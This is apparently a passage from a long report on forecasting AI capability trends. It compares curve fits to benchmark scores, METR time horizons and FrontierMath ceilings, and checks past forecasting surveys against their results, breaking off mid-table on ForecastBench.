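METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. After correcting its statistical model in March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the interval's width to the suite being nearly saturated and having few very long tasks, many of them with estimated rather than measured times. The upper end is 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

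For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks new releases, calls values above 16 hours unreliable. The spring 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was only a lower bound of 16 hours, and the readings for GPT-5.6 Sol varied too much to be usable. The series therefore provides little evidence about the speed of progress after early 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next round of evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article also gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but Kwa and colleagues' figure was seven months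 for the whole period and close to four only for recent models.

### Mathematics and programming compared with other work

Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, wherever a program can check the result. This works well in mathematics and programming, so error rates should fall faster there than elsewhere. The series in this table roughly fit that expectation, except for ARC-AGI-3.

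| Tasks | Period | Gain in log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March to September 2026 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, sound problems | July 2025 to September 2026 | 0.44 |
| METR's software tasks, at a fixed length | since 2024 | about 0.2 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | March to October 2026 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Text-based work tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

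The figure for METR's tasks combines a doubling time of 89 days with a β of 0.86. The figure for work tasks comes from the halving times Mertens and colleagues reported at success rates of 60% to 70%.

The differences in this table overstate the differences in progress. As with the slopes in the ECI, log-odds rise faster on a set of similar tasks than on a varied one. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 very hard mathematics problems, while Mertens and colleagues' 6,000 tasks come from all kinds of occupations. The measurements also cover different periods.

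OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete tasks from its researchers' daily work without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The failure rate therefore fell at a pace that would halve it every 14 months on the shorter tasks and every 17 months on the longer ones. These are the company's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to delegate.

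Within this one field, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Since the last group is programming, tasks can clearly be hard even in a domain that developers train for.

Comparisons between domains work better when they use the same models and the same unit. Kwa and colleagues also computed time horizons for SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the human time estimates. The benchmark's annotators assumed an engineer who already knew the code, which may make the easy tasks look shorter than they would be for a contractor and so widen the range of task lengths. The tasks were also public, and both factors would make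 progress look faster than it was.

They also rated their longer tasks for messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds more widely, models' performance on messy work will lag behind their performance on tidy work by a fairly constant amount. But a program could score all of these tasks, so even the messiest was tidier than much real work.

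Developers' models also differ in which domains they are strongest in. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. A frontier series for one domain can therefore jump when a developer that specialises in it releases a model, even if other developers' models have not improved.

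ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be a test that training had not targeted, and its scores in spring 2026 were consistent with that, staying below 1% while models improved on other tests. Its scores then rose faster than those on any other test in the table. Either practice on similar games or broader ability could explain the rise, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

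According to Newsroom America, one of METR's new open-ended tasks asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. It is impossible to calculate a rate of progress on this task yet, because a model can get much better at it and still score zero, as nearly happened on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

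## Which curve should be extrapolated, and how far ahead?

Suppose the best score on a test is 10% at the start, 20% after six months and 35% after twelve. Forecasting a later score requires an assumption about what will stay constant. Each row of the table shows one curve, fitted to the three scores by least squares on the scale where it is a straight line, then extended to later dates.

| Curve | What stays constant | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
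|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay of the error rate | Percentage cut in error per month | 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Straight line | Gain in points per month | 47% | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic | Gain in log-odds per month | 54% | 72% | 93% |
| Logistic with a 60% ceiling | The same, with 60% as the highest possible score | 47% | 54% | 59% |
| Exponential growth of the score | Percentage rise in score per month | 67% | 125% | 438% |

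All five curves pass within 2.5 points of every score. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error of these scores is between 2 and 3.5 points, so the data can't show which curve is right. Exponential growth fits better than exponential decay, and the only reason to reject it is that no score can exceed 100%. The other four forecasts span 10 points at month 18, 20 at month 24 and 34 at month 36.

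### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling L, pace s and midpoint m is

score = L × σ(s(t − m))

Well before the midpoint, this is almost the same as L × e^(−sm) × e^(st), which is plain exponential growth. We can therefore estimate the pace s and the product L × e^(−sm) from early scores, but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/s gives nearly the same early scores. In the example, the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling has its midpoint at month 17, still in the future, while the one with a 60% ceiling passed its midpoint at month 10. The two differ by at most a point over the first year.

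Ceilings fitted to real scores are unreliable too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly) to the record scores on several benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. Each benchmark had only about 7 to 10 records. The logistic curve fitted GPQA Diamond best, with a ceiling of 92%, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3%. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104% fitted the programming test HumanEval best, and a straight line, which must eventually pass 100%, fitted MATH best. The margins were often tiny. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic and Gompertz curves differed by 0.1 on the AIC, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. People usually ignore AIC differences below about 2.

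METR's time horizons have no upper limit, so they could grow exponentially. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. METR had also tried a logistic curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

The two fits use different scales. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest horizons largely determine their curve. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a doubling from 2 to 4 seconds counts as much as one from 1 to 2 hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors of the two fits is unfair, and that the data alone can't rule out either curve. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

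Their simple logistic curve soon failed. o3, released seven weeks before the curve's midpoint, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the ceiling was around four hours. By March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Nguyen and Fithian still find exponential growth in data that run to Claude Mythos in May 2026.

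### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves is the most systematic test of which shape predicts best. It used four capability measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

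Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is capability and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a change of pace |
| Line with at most one break | The data choose whether and when it breaks | A change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
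| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Constant percentage growth in the pace |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first well-known one.

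A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. The method, called expanding-window cross-validation, is a series of backtests:

1. Take the early part of the series, long enough to give each curve at least four or five points. For the ECI, this part ended in June 2024.
2. Fit all eight curves to it and predict every later score.
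3. Record the typical error for the next score and for all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
4. Add one more observation to the early part and repeat.

Epoch AI chose six months as the main horizon before it ran the comparison. This horizon includes every score up to six months ahead, so many of the forecasts covered a shorter period. Epoch AI also removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether the best curve changed. It describes this check as approximate, not as a formal test.

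The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. That uncertainty matters for long forecasts, because a steeper line and a hyperbola that give similar predictions for the next six months can give very different ones for the next three years.

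On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their recent training at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models before reasoning models appeared, so the test might have missed a real acceleration.

Epoch AI states two other limits. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well, so other work may not have sped up as much. The label "reasoning" also covers more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer, and written-out reasoning. These changes came within months of each other, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

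The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024, when the ECI backtests begin, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had come out. The result supports using two lines now, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have used them in time. Apart from the curves with a break, every candidate is straight or bends upwards, so the comparison was designed to find acceleration and would have been poor at finding a gradual slowdown. The three measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability estimated by the ECI's method explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

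### When a new training method breaks the trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also backtested a straight line. It fitted the line to the capabilities of models that set records before September 2024, extended it by a year, and got a forecast slightly below what happened. Every model that set a record during that year was a reasoning model. The cutoff was deliberately the worst available, just before reasoning models arrived, so the small miss is fairly reassuring about one-year forecasts. But this is a single test, and the same difference in slope would produce a larger miss over three years.

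A trend plotted against dates continues only while whatever drives it keeps growing at the same pace. Until 2024, developers improved models largely by training bigger ones on more text. They then gained two more ways to improve models, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning and letting a model work longer on each question. Scores jumped when the first reasoning models came out. The slope probably rose as well, because developers had spent little on this kind of reinforcement learning and could increase that spending quickly. Forecasters could not have predicted either change from earlier scores.

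The pace can fall again for the same reason. Ge and colleagues offer a second model in which the time horizon is a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

One model of METR's data multiplies two logistic curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, with estimated midpoints of November 2024 and June 2026. A product of staggered logistic curves provably grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually shrinking rate, until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then levels off. On this view, the long exponential trend is a series of separate improvements, each taking over as the previous one runs out, and it needs a new breakthrough to continue.

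This forecast is nearly the same as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the data available to Ge and colleagues could hardly distinguish the two. METR's older tasks can't distinguish them either, because they don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose steeply until September 2026, and METR reported in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. A general plateau from mid-2026 therefore looks unlikely, though the broader claim that growth depends on new methods arriving in time remains plausible.

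#### What the interval leaves out

Forecasters often give a 95% interval around a fitted line. Its usual formula is

forecast ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the scores from the line, n is the number of scores, T is the date of the forecast, t̄ is the average date of the scores, and t* is a multiplier that is large when n is small. The interval widens as T gets further from t̄, but the formula holds only if the curve is right and its slope never changes.

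For the logistic curve in the opening example, the interval at month 24 is 60% to 82%. Although t* is 12.7 with only three scores, the interval excludes the forecasts of 52%, 54% and 59% from the other possible curves.

For example, the ECI method estimates a gain of 0.55 capability units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allowed the slope to change once, it found a gain of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Both rates lie outside the interval, which describes the average across the two periods. Over three years, the interval implies a gain of 1.35 to 2.0 units, while the earlier rate would give about 1.1 and the later rate about 2.1.

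#### Noticing a break

Forecasters can't know in advance when a trend will break, so they need to notice breaks early. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated series in which the pace of improvement suddenly doubled, fitted a line with one break, and raised an alarm if the later slope was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

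The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the pace really doubled in one of ten series, the method would raise about 3.4 false alarms in the other nine, so fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine even if it never missed the real doubling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

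In the historical data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold threshold. The estimated break, in spring 2024, came some months before the release of o1-preview. Either the date is imprecise, which is likely with so few record-setting models, or something else had already sped up progress.

A change in the test can also look like a break in the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its time horizon. One doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend that used old values for early models and new values for later ones would therefore appear to speed up at the switch. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

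### Extrapolating on training compute

Some forecasters plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of against the date. If developers can't afford to keep increasing compute at the present rate, the trend over time will break, but the relation between compute and scores may still hold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an early study, Owen (2024), for the finding that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part. Extrapolating against compute therefore still leaves the ceiling unknown. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that models improve overall as developers scale them up, but that specific capabilities had been hard to predict. *Observational Scaling Laws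 and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) tried to avoid training a series of models for each forecast. It extracted a few underlying abilities from existing models' benchmark scores, related these abilities to compute, and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks.

Later studies tested how far ahead such curves can predict. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a curve to models trained with less compute and predicted the performance of the one trained with the most. For the models and benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the fit used only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several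 ways in which these forecasts fail. One explanation is that training steadily raises the probability a model assigns to the right text, while its test score rises only when the right answer becomes the most probable one.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the relation between compute and score stays the same over time. They collected about 7,000 versions of open-weight models and estimated, for each level of compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then fitted an S-curve to the models from one period and checked it on those from the next.

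On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models scoring below the curve fitted to earlier models stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. At 96%, twice as many models beat the curve as intended. On a set of hard mathematics problems, models kept exceeding the old curve because developers were getting more out of the same compute. The periods were mostly three months long, and the checks covered only levels of compute present in both periods. The study therefore shows that the relation between compute and scores is fairly stable on some tests, but it doesn't show how well the curve predicts the scores of larger models.

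The mathematics result points to the main weakness of forecasting from compute. The forecaster must still extrapolate gains in efficiency over time, and a new training method can change that trend just as abruptly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. With compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the frontier's rate of 0.55.

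Outsiders usually lack the data to forecast the leading models' performance from training compute. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026. For the same reason, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used only release dates as its input. Developers know their own compute and can make compute-based forecasts internally, but everyone else has to rely mostly on release dates.

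### Problems solved at least once

Repeated attempts give a different kind of forecast, because they show which problems a current model can sometimes solve. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries, averaged over all problems. With 32 tries, a model has a 97% chance of solving a problem that it solves on 10% of single tries, and a 28% chance if it solves the problem on only 1% of them. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so problems that a model already solves occasionally are good candidates for the next release to solve reliably.

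Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) applied this idea to the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It used 32 runs of GPT-5 and 16 of ChatGPT Agent.

| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

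The gain from each doubling of the number of runs was about one percentage point smaller than from the previous doubling. Extending this pattern, Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to level off below 50%. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

Together, the runs available to Epoch AI, including those of other models, had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent was the only model to solve 14 of these, probably because only it could search the web. To estimate the limit for models of that time, Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for the other models, for a total of 70%. Allowing for up to 10% flawed problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for those models. It also projected that a single run would reach 70% in the first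 half of 2026.

#### What happened to the estimate

The estimate assumed far too few flawed problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* implies that the June 2026 update left only 172 of the 300 problems (57%) unchanged, counting the ten public ones. By October 2025, models had solved the same share of problems at least once.

Some of the 165 solved problems may have been among those later corrected, because not every error makes the original answer wrong. But if few were, the models of 2025 had collectively solved nearly every sound problem already, and the ceiling Epoch AI saw in its repeated runs would then have come mostly from errors in the benchmark. A problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that is too hard, even after another 100 tries.

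GPT-5.4 Pro later solved about half of the original problems in Tiers 1–3. This is well below the projected 70%, which may have been impossible to reach with so many flawed problems. Counting only the sound problems, the score is about 88%, so progress on what the forecast was meant to predict was faster than projected.

Over a single release, the list of Tier 4 problems that models had already solved was a good guide to which ones the next model would solve. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and only 4 of the other 35.

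Over longer periods it was far too pessimistic. After that run in January, the list of solved problems stood at 17, or 35%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in one run. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the corrected Tier 4. About 40% of the original problems were flawed, so the January list covered perhaps 60% of the sound ones, and models solved almost all of the rest within eight months.

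#### Why unsolved problems can fall quickly

Epoch AI's estimate includes an example of how this can happen. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so it would need around 700 tries for an even chance of at least one success. A hundred tries would probably all fail. If the next release gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem on about one try in three.

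Training experiments show a similar pattern. *AuXSpec* (2026) gave models up to 256 tries at each of 300 problems that required a formal description of what a program does. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 257 at least once. Afterwards it solved 289, including all but one of those 257 and 33 of the 43 it hadn't solved before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can make a small group of new tasks solvable, at the edge of what the model could do before.

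*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model's accuracy on one try can rise while the number of problems it solves in 256 tries falls. The model may become more reliable on familiar problems but stop finding the unusual approaches that occasionally solved hard ones. Both numbers are therefore worth tracking from release to release. If accuracy on one try rises but the number of problems solved in 256 tries doesn't, the gain is in reliability, and it will end when accuracy on one try reaches the share of problems solved in 256.

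All of this requires a test on which random guesses are rarely right. On a four-option test, 32 random guesses at a question include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

### Working rules

No study has established exact limits for these choices. The numbers below are judgements based on the tests above.

1. With fewer than five releases, don't choose a single curve. Give the range of forecasts from several, as in the opening table. Count releases and not interpolated days.
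2. Fit single tests in log-odds, and only while scores are between about 5% and 95%. Outside that range, use an index that combines several tests.
3. Fit the line once to the whole series and once to the part since the last known change in training method. If the two disagree, report both. The recent part deserves more weight, just as Thomas and colleagues found that recent scores predict better than averages over many years, but it also has fewer points.
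4. Forecast six months ahead by default. For a year ahead, give a wide range. Don't forecast further ahead than the series reaches back.
5. Take the ceiling from an audit of the questions. A fitted ceiling means little unless scores have already levelled off, and even then the cause may be flawed questions. Without an audit, repeat the forecast with at least two ceilings, for example 95% and 70%.
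6. Backtest the method on the same series, and make the interval at least as wide as its past errors at the same horizon. Then add the forecasts for a pace that halves and one that doubles, since the breaks found so far were about that large.
7. Refit after every release. If the pace seems to have changed, wait for two or three more releases or look for the same change in another series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing independent trends in this way, but many published trends share models, tests or testers. In Costa's audit, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR alone.

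In the opening example, the sixth rule changes the forecast considerably. At month 18, the logistic curve gives 54%, and halving or doubling the pace gives a range of 45% to 72%. At month 24, the curve gives 72%, and the range is 54% to 93%, about twice as wide as the interval from the usual formula. A 60% ceiling would lower the bottom of that range further.

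## How have forecasts from such trends turned out?

Forecasts published before the results came in are a stricter test than backtests, because anyone who runs a backtest already knows roughly how the series continued, which makes it easier to pick a good curve. Few such forecasts concern AI benchmarks, and the most useful set comes from a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress.

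### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could use any forecasting method. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, say they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they already expected fast progress.

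| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld has everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column covers the respondents who gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure.

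On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40.

#### FrontierMath and RE-Bench: close, with some luck

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect only because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. No trend line could have helped people who answered before the announcement to predict this jump. Their median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 beat their forecast for 2025 before the year began. People who answered afterwards read too much into a single jump, and their median was about 10 points above the result.

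The flawed problems in FrontierMath also affect how to grade these forecasts. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected the score to pass 50% and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The published score was 40.7%, but correcting for the flawed problems that Epoch AI later found in Tiers 1–3 raises it to about 71% of the sound problems. A forecast of 75% would therefore have been a good estimate of what models could do, despite being far above the published score.

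The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the median forecast was too low. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximums, apparently without checking what the maximum was.

#### SWE-bench Verified: a ceiling nobody had measured

Respondents who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that developers were working hard to improve on it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Some also used the 71.7% reported for o3 as a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues note that this score was the best of five attempts, while the survey counted only single attempts.

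A trend line would have done no better. In a comment on wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), Aaron Staley listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, including 33.4% in June 2024 and 49.0% in October. A line through these two points in log-odds reaches 90% by December 2025. If the highest possible score is 84%, as OpenAI's later audit of the flawed tasks implies, the same method gives 80%, almost exactly the actual score. Two points are far too few to trust such a close match, but the comparison suggests that the predicted pace was about right and that most of the error came from ignoring the ceiling.

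Epoch AI doubted this explanation, because earlier analyses had put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%. It also found that models had together solved 87% of the tasks at least once, so 84% can't be a strict limit.

Staley himself assumed that scores would keep rising by the same number of points each month. They had risen by about 3.5 points a month up to May 2025, so he forecast 83% for the end of August. The best score that summer was 74.5%. His trend would have reached 97% by December.

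#### Cybench and OSWorld: too low

The survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score so far, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over the year. The same gain from 45% would have put their forecast at 71%, so the outdated starting score explains roughly half of the 20-point miss.

The rest of the error came mainly from assuming too low a slope. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found that many just called the test hard, without extrapolating. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

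Respondents disagreed about what limited progress on OSWorld. Some thought it was engineering work, which developers could speed up by spending more on it. Others thought it was interpreting images, which language models did poorly, but they didn't know that a model can do many of the tasks without using images of the screen.

A trend-line forecast for OSWorld depends heavily on the exact dates of the scores. The best score was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. If the 24.5% dates from December, a straight line in log-odds predicts 54% for the end of 2025. If it dates from two months earlier, the line predicts 70%. An update in July 2025 also altered most of the test's tasks, and about a tenth of them use live data from the web, so part of the forecast's error may have nothing to do with the models.

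The same questions were also on the forecasting site Metaculus, where three or four people answered each one. Their forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and 52.3% for OSWorld. These were more accurate than the survey's forecasts on the first, equally accurate on the second and less accurate on the third.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

Survey respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure, the lowest share in the survey.

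Here too the starting figure was out of date. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would give at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Extrapolating the previous year's growth would have worked better. Revenue had grown from roughly $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion, and growth at the same rate would have brought it to $24 billion. That is still too low, because growth sped up to 4.8-fold.

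Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in a given area.

| Risk area | Median probability of a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The median respondent scored 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

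Respondents had mostly doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI replaced the rating system used to measure this in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved for that reason, but the final grading counts it as a yes.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

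### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

An older contest shows that forecasts can be far too low when scores jump suddenly. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests each June until 2025. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

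Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, set the MATH record of 50.3% on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. No line through the earlier scores would have predicted the jump. Afterwards, extending the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% in log-odds would have given a forecast of about 95% for June 2023, but the result was 69.6%.

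The better forecasts for 2023 came from people who neither ignored the jump nor extended it. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast performance on MATH by estimating how much each likely improvement would add, such as a larger model, better prompting or fine-tuning (further training) on more data. The actual result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile. Some of his accuracy came from offsetting errors, because he had forgotten that new models would also have more data in their initial training. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of only 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range.

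The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to anticipate Minerva.

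### ForecastBench and the date of parity

ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, tests models on yes-or-no questions about future events. Half the questions are about data series such as inflation, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The scores are adjusted for question difficulty because the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common.

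In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger fitted a straight line to the best models' scores. On that line, scores improve by 0.016 a year and reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026. Others had fitted similar lines earlier and got very different results.

| Forecast | Fitted to | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|
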